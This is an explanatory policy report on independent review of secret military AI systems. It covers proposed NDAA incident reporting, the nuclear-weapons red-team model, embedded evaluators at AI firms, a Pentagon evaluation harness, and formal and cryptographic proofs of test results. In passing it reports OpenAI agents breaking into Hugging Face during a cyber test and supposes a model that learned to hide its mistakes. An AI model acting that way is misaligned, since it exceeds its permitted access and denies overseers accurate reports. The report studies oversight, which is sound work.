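The 2027 bill might add a way to report failures. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme to record, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during testing. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the proposal provides for protected disclosures but leaves other details vague. The definition of an incident will matter a great deal, because an engineer can easily report that a model mistook a bus for a launcher, but people may not see a test that was never run as an incident.

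The subcommittee also wanted to close the gap that leaves targeting software outside the directive on autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises a section that would make the Pentagon update its rules for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, a description that fits Maven well. The new rules would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and rapid retesting, and make the systems auditable. Another section would create a framework for deploying new AI models rapidly, which could conflict with the updated rules if retesting takes longer than deployment.

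Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share software with another company or laboratory for official work, so an independent reviewer could examine the code. The Senate version would cover only noncommercial products and services, which would probably leave out language models that companies also sell to the public. Field's comparison also includes a plan to eliminate about 40 reporting requirements. Some of those reports may be useless, but ending them would leave committees with fewer documents in which they could notice a missing test.

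The House passed its bill on 22 July with the incident programme included, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, partly because Democrats objected to military action against Iran. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders hoped to combine the bill with a temporary spending measure before government funding ran out on 11 December. Negotiators had not released a final text, so any of these provisions could still be changed or dropped.

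Oversight may change in January even without a new law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats, who are due to take control of both chambers, have pledged intense scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. Knowledge of waived programmes should carry over, because the Pentagon already has to brief the senior member of each party. A senior minority member who becomes chairman will have much more power to call hearings on those programmes.

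### Britain's committees and auditors

British law has no direct equivalent of section 119. The House of Commons Defence Committee can question ministers and request documents, but ministers largely decide which secret documents it sees. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both houses of Parliament, has stronger access under a 2013 law. It oversees the intelligence agencies and some of the defence ministry's intelligence work. However, ministers can withhold sensitive material from it, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. Parliament is therefore better placed to examine a British version of SKYNET than a secret drone detector bought by the Royal Air Force.

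The National Audit Office has a legal right to the government documents it reasonably needs, and it reports to Parliament. It examines whether departments spend money well but may not question the merits of their policies. Its auditors could ask whether the Ministry of Defence had paid for a test that nobody ran, or whether a project had followed JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. They could not object to the decision to use AI for targeting.

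In Britain, governments of both main parties kept the Chevaline programme, an upgrade to the Polaris nuclear missile, secret from Parliament as a whole for years. A minister disclosed it in 1980, when its cost had reached about £1 billion. Parliament strengthened its auditors' powers in 1983, but it still relies heavily on ministers to tell it that a secret programme exists.

### How much secrecy do test records need?

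There are serious reasons to keep access lists short. If an enemy learned that the detector fails in snow, the Air Force might need months to fix it. A clearance does not prevent leaks, as Edward Snowden showed. People also remember what they have read after they leave a programme, so each new reader adds a risk that may last for years.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that last point matters. In the earlier example, five reviewers had about a 14 per cent chance of finding a fault and 20 had about 46 per cent. Suppose each reviewer also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the programme's secrets in any year. Over one year, moving from five reviewers to 20 raises the chance of a leak from 0.5 to 2 per cent, and the larger group is worth having if a leak would do less than about 21 times as much harm as the undiscovered fault. Over ten years, the same increase in reviewers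 raises the chance of a leak from about 5 to 18 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 2.4 times. An official who worries about the long term can reasonably want a shorter list than one who thinks only about the next test.

The calculation counts every reader as seeing everything, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether a test took place needs to see much less.

| Question about the launcher detector | Record a reviewer needs | Value of the record to an enemy |
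|---|---|---|
| Did the contract require a winter test? | The test clause | Low |
| Did anyone run it? | A dated log and the name of the person in charge | Low, unless the programme's existence is secret |
| Did testers use the version now in service? | The version numbers of the tested and fielded software | Low |
| Did the test images resemble real winter video? | A sample of the images and their origin | High, because they show what the sensors can see |
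| How often did the detector miss launchers in snow? | Results by terrain and type of camouflage | Very high |

The security case for secrecy is strong for the last two rows and fairly weak for the others. An outsider could establish that a test was missing without learning where the detector fails. Waived programmes are harder, since even a test log could reveal that the programme exists. But the committee leaders who already know about the programme could read the log without anyone else being told.

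A log cannot show whether a test was any good. The NSA tested SKYNET, and a log would have recorded that, but only the detailed slides revealed that the agency had relied on seven known couriers. If outside reviewers could see only that a test had taken place, a contractor in a hurry could run an easy test and the reviewers could not tell it from a hard one.

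## Proposals for outside review that protects secrets

A reviewer has to see a secret test to judge whether it was hard enough, but doesn't have to publish it. American nuclear weapons laboratories have reviewed one another's most secret work this way for decades.

### The yearly check on nuclear weapons

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so its engineers could no longer test a complete warhead. In 1995 President Clinton ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons were still safe and reliable, and Congress later required it by law. Three government laboratories do most of the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the parts that produce the nuclear explosion, and Sandia designs most of the rest.

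Current law, as given in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the head of each laboratory and the commander of US nuclear forces to assess every type of weapon they are responsible for. Each laboratory head must also set up a red team, which includes experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) reports that red team members could interview employees without telling managers first. But they had no budget of their own and could not run experiments, so they depended on asking good questions.

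Other teams repeat the calculations. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, explains that four Livermore teams assess four types of Los Alamos weapon. They brief the Los Alamos director in August, and he signs his own letter by the end of September. The two laboratories use different computer codes and models of how plutonium behaves, so both have more reason to trust results that agree. The teams try to find out why any results disagree.

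The laboratory heads and the commander must report by 1 December. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy may add comments but must send the reports to the president unchanged by 1 February. He must forward them to Congress by 15 March. If he doesn't, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March. All of this stays classified. The reports must also describe anything that made an accurate assessment harder. On the A-12, by contrast, Navy managers could cut a warning to one page and then keep quiet about it.

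The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how an outside reviewer found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviews had missed. The error was in a safety feature of a system that arms and fires a warhead. The reviewer came from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and had not worked on weapons systems. The Air Force made changes as a result. In other cases the Air Force or Navy did not follow the reviewers' advice, perhaps because of cost. The laboratories supplied these examples themselves, so they show that review can work but not how many errors it misses.

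The reviewers' independence is also limited, because one government agency oversees all three laboratories and staff move between them. Some observers told the National Academies committee that sharing codes and methods could make the laboratories less independent.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear assessment takes about 14 months. A model that changed every month would go through about 14 versions in that time, so a yearly review couldn't approve each one. Reviewers could instead examine how a programme tests its updates, then repeat the tests on a few randomly chosen versions. The nuclear laboratories do something similar when they pick weapons at random each year and take them apart. They would also report an urgent fault without waiting for the yearly assessment, and AI reviewers would need the same freedom.

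The use of separate teams and tools carries over well to AI. If two teams independently built tests for the launcher detector, and it found 90 per cent of launchers in one test and 70 per cent in the other, the programme office would know that it had to explain the difference. AI testers also have an advantage over nuclear engineers, because they can run the complete system thousands of times.

It would be harder to find reviewers as capable as the builders. For a large language model, the obvious candidates work for rival companies that want the same contract. The National Academies committee describes a competition between Los Alamos and Livermore to design a new warhead, in which each team criticised the other's design in front of the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the competition left lasting mistrust. The laboratories' yearly assessments of each other's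 work cause less friction because the results go to the director who requested them and do not decide who gets funding.

Review also takes a lot of work. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 nuclear weapons reviews a year, roughly half of them internal. In the 1990s, two full teams spent years separately re-examining one warhead, the W76. The laboratories then switched to smaller reviews, which they found less cumbersome.

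### Cleared teams with access to everything

An independent AI team would need security clearances, places on the programme's access list, and contractual rights to the code, weights and raw test data. For the launcher detector, the team would run the model on its own secure computers, look for wrong labels and duplicated video, and add tests the contractor had not seen. It could discover that there had been no winter test, or that the winter test had used only light snow and launchers in the open.

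Neither the contractor nor the programme office should choose the review team, since both want the system in service. The Pentagon's test office could choose it if it had enough staff. Congress could fund the reviewers' posts separately and give them fixed terms, so that nobody could dismiss them for an awkward finding.

Six reviewers at $300,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, or 4.5 per cent of the detector's $40 million price. If the team spent two months on each system, it could review six a year, at $300,000 per system. Adding six people to each access list would raise the yearly chance of a leak by about 0.6 percentage points, using the earlier assumption of a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk per reader. Two months is too long to hold up every software update, so the team would do one full review and then return for major changes.

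The closest working example for commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements allow tests in classified environments, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* adds that experts from across the government can take part, and that companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards so evaluators can look for dangers.

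Companies have been willing to let government specialists at CAISI test unreleased models, but CAISI evaluates models for national security risks, mainly before public release. A model could do well in these evaluations and still leave an important doubt out of an intelligence summary. The published accounts do not describe CAISI testing the versions of models that the Pentagon has connected to its own data and tools.

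Outsiders also have trouble judging the tests themselves. In August 2026, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the administration would not publish its framework for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models. The columnist thought the government had little worth hiding yet because the science was young. That may be right, but outside criticism is at least as necessary when a test is vague as when it is good.

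### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some faults. It cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, well before any final version existed. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants work as an embedded evaluator, but the example supports the argument.

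The companies have since agreed different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

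| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What the particular assessment needs |
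| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | Terms not public | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

The companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own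 money.

None of the published terms covers classified military work. Anthropic keeps customer data off limits, presumably including any government prompts and files it holds. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and on the company's internal use. Neither company could let evaluators into a classified network, because only the government can grant clearances and access. A separate, secret agreement could exist, but there is no public evidence of one.

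The evaluators could still help the military indirectly. If Apollo found that a model had learned during training to hide its mistakes, a classified copy with the same weights would probably have the same fault. Somebody would then have to tell the Pentagon, and cleared testers would have to check whether the fault mattered for the tasks soldiers give the model.

METR already protects companies' secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic monitoring for unauthorised access and security tests or audits at least once a year. Handling classified files would also require cleared staff and government-approved rooms, and METR could then publish much less.

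### Mystic Depot and the AI test range

A government that owns its tests can run them on every supplier's model without sending a new team each time. On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a system for doing this, called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes its two parts. One is a set of benchmarks, or standard tasks with scoring rules, for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The other is an evaluation harness, software that connects to a model, gives it the tasks, scores its answers and reports the results.

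The harness would have to work on networks with no outside connection. It would simulate failing communications, attack the model with hostile prompts, and test new versions automatically. Peck (2026) notes in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the harness should also compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Such a comparison could have shown whether an analyst found more tanks with Maven than without it.

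Companies would build the tools, but the government would pay for them and own the criteria. The solicitation called for a system that favours no vendor, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the benchmarks should use openly available models to set fair baselines. A sensible contract would also bar the company that builds a test from selling a model that has to pass it.

The solicitation also asked for "gaming resistance", because a supplier can raise its score without improving its model. Suppose a model that is right 80 per cent of the time is tested on 1,000 questions. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the supplier submits 20 equally good versions with independent errors and reports only the best score, that score will average about 82.4 per cent. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, recording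 all of them and using new questions for the final test.

Once the tools exist, testing an update could take only hours, and the supplier would never need to see the questions. But a benchmark finds only the faults its designers thought to test for. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less dependable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. The solicitation asked for a harness that could assess any AI system, including agents, so Mystic Depot would have to handle these harder cases too. Reviewers with security clearances would also need to critique its secret benchmarks, or a badly chosen set of questions could stay in use for years.

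Proposals were due on 24 March. The solicitation is good evidence of what the government wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a working system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making such tests a formal part of Pentagon testing. That would matter more than the software, because a programme manager in a hurry can ignore an optional tool.

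The AI test range is at an even earlier stage. In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave two senior White House officials until 3 September to draw up a plan for secure computing. The plan was to include a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provided the money. The memorandum doesn't say who would run the range or whether outsiders could use it, and no plan appears to be public.

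A physical range could test things that a benchmark can't. Testers could park a real launcher under netting, or jam a drone's radio and see what the operator did. A range would be expensive to build, programmes would have to queue for it, and foreign satellites might watch outdoor tests. If the range turns out to be mainly a computing centre, it would have fewer of these drawbacks but would add less to Mystic Depot.

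### Mathematical proof of critical code

A mathematical proof can show that a program works in every possible case, not just the cases tested, provided that engineers can state exactly what the program should do. They write the requirement in formal logic and construct a proof that the code meets it. A small program then checks each step of the proof. A cleared official can run this checker on a classified computer without trusting the people who wrote the proof.

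DARPA, the research agency that funded Have Blue, tried this in a project called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its contractors rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They used seL4, an operating-system core with a proof that it enforces the boundaries between programs. If an intruder took over the camera software, those boundaries should keep him out of the flight controls. In 2015 professional hackers started with control of one part of Little Bird's computer and tried for about six weeks to break into the rest, without success.

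For the launcher detector, a proof could show that a corrupted video file can't change the software that releases a weapon. A proof would also have been valuable for NGC2, where every user could open all the data, although engineers would still have had to write the right access rules. Such proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware, and they don't protect against an intruder who has stolen a valid password.

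The expense of formal verification limits its use. The developers of the seL4 kernel reported in 2009 that their proof had taken about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $6 million, or nearly $700 a line. At the same rate, a million-line application would cost almost $700 million. HACMS engineers therefore concentrated on the critical parts and used seL4 to isolate the rest. The buying office would normally pay for the proof, and it could ask a government laboratory to check the requirements, since the proof is useless if they are wrong.

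Engineers also have to repair a proof when they change the code. PROVERS, a DARPA programme announced in 2023, aims to make such repairs practical for ordinary software developers. If it succeeds, proofs would suit software that changes every month much better than they did in 2009.

Proofs about trained models remain much narrower. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some properties of experimental networks, each with only 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They could state those properties using ranges of numbers, such as what a network should advise when another aircraft is beyond a certain distance. Methods have improved since, but nobody can write an exact definition of "launcher" that covers every camera, shadow and piece of netting. Testers therefore still have to measure how well the detector recognises launchers, even when proofs cover the software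 around it.

### Cryptographic proof of a test score

A contractor could test one model and deliver another, or simply invent the score. Cryptography can help reviewers detect both without seeing the model. The contractor first publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the weights. Adding a random secret number *r* makes guessing harder still. If *w* stands for the weights, the contractor publishes

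*h* = Hash(*w*, *r*).

After the test, the contractor produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. This proof shows that the contractor knows weights *w* and a number *r* that produce *h*, and that a model with those weights scored at least 90 per cent on a particular test. The test can have its own hash, so its questions stay secret too. A congressional aide could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

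The aide would still not know whether the questions were good. If testers left out snow, the proof would confirm an excellent score without showing how the system performs in snow. An independent office therefore has to write the questions and keep them from the contractor until the weights are fixed. The contractor would pay for the computing, and whoever inspects the fielded system would have to confirm that its weights match *h*.

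Researchers have built such proofs for image models and fairly small language models. One team reported in 2024 that it could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 runs would take 75 hours. A full test could take far longer, because a model needs many runs to write a long answer. Larger models would also take more time. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used the method on a classified model.

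An alternative that takes less computation is to run the test in a protected area inside a chip, which signs a statement identifying the model it ran. This adds little delay, but anyone relying on the statement has to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from some processors of this kind.

For most secret programmes, a simpler check than cryptographic proof would be enough. If the government holds the weights, its testers can run the test themselves, record a hash of the weights and compare it with the hash of the deployed version. Cryptographic proof is worth the extra effort mainly when a company won't hand over its weights, or when officials want to convince someone who isn't allowed to see them.

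The table shows how the four proposals would cope with particular faults in the launcher detector.

| Fault | Cleared team | Government benchmark | Proof of code | Cryptographic proof of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software gives an intruder access to weapon controls | Probably finds it | Misses it, unless it includes cyber attacks | Rules it out, if the requirement covers it | Misses it |
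| Training labels confuse cranes with launchers | Finds it by checking labels | Finds the effect if the test has cranes with correct labels | Misses it | Confirms the score, whatever the labels |
| Detector fails in snow | Finds it with winter video | Finds it if the test includes snow | Misses it | Confirms a low score if the test includes snow |
| Fielded version differs from the tested one | Finds it by comparing versions | Finds it only if testers record versions | Finds it only if someone matches the fielded code to the proof | Finds it if someone checks the hash |

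### Advice and the power to stop

A reviewer can find a serious fault and still have no power to act on it. METR reviewed part of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe while automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after taking expected revisions into account. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey. METR could publish its judgment but could not stop Anthropic from using its models. Nuclear red teams also only advise, although the law requires that a summary of their findings go to Congress.

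According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive wants stronger oversight, with mandatory outside tests and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Amodei's four risk areas are cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those risks worse. An agency focused on these areas might never examine whether a targeting system recognises a school.

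Pentagon officials can already deny a system an authority to operate or reject an autonomous weapon. But they work for the department that wants the system, and neither power covers the accuracy of targeting software that only advises an analyst.

There is a reasonable case against giving outsiders a veto. They might be blamed for approving a system that fails but would rarely be blamed for delaying one that would have saved lives, so they have a reason to be too cautious. A veto also makes every reported fault more expensive for the contractor, because the report may stop delivery. In the formula for the A-12 contractors, that raises *D* and gives engineers' managers more reason to hide faults from reviewers. The nuclear assessments suggest that people speak more freely when a review does not directly decide funding.

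Purely advisory review has the opposite weakness, because officials may not act on what it finds. In the earlier example, a 60 per cent chance of finding a fault and a 30 per cent chance that somebody would act on it gave a combined chance of 18 per cent. Congress could make action more likely by requiring a temporary hold. If cleared reviewers reported a serious fault, the Pentagon could not field the system until a named senior official had either fixed it or accepted the risk in writing, with a copy to the defence committees. If this raised the chance of action to 80 per cent, the combined chance would be 48 per cent. In the example with a $50 million delay and a $200 million penalty, the contractor does better to report a fault than hide it once the combined chance exceeds 25 per cent, so the hold would give it a reason to report.

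In an emergency the official could accept the risk within an hour, so a hold would not have to keep a useful weapon from troops under attack. The hold would need a narrow definition of "serious", such as a missing compulsory test or an error rate above the limit in the contract. Otherwise reviewers could stop a programme over minor faults, and officials would soon start signing waivers without reading them.
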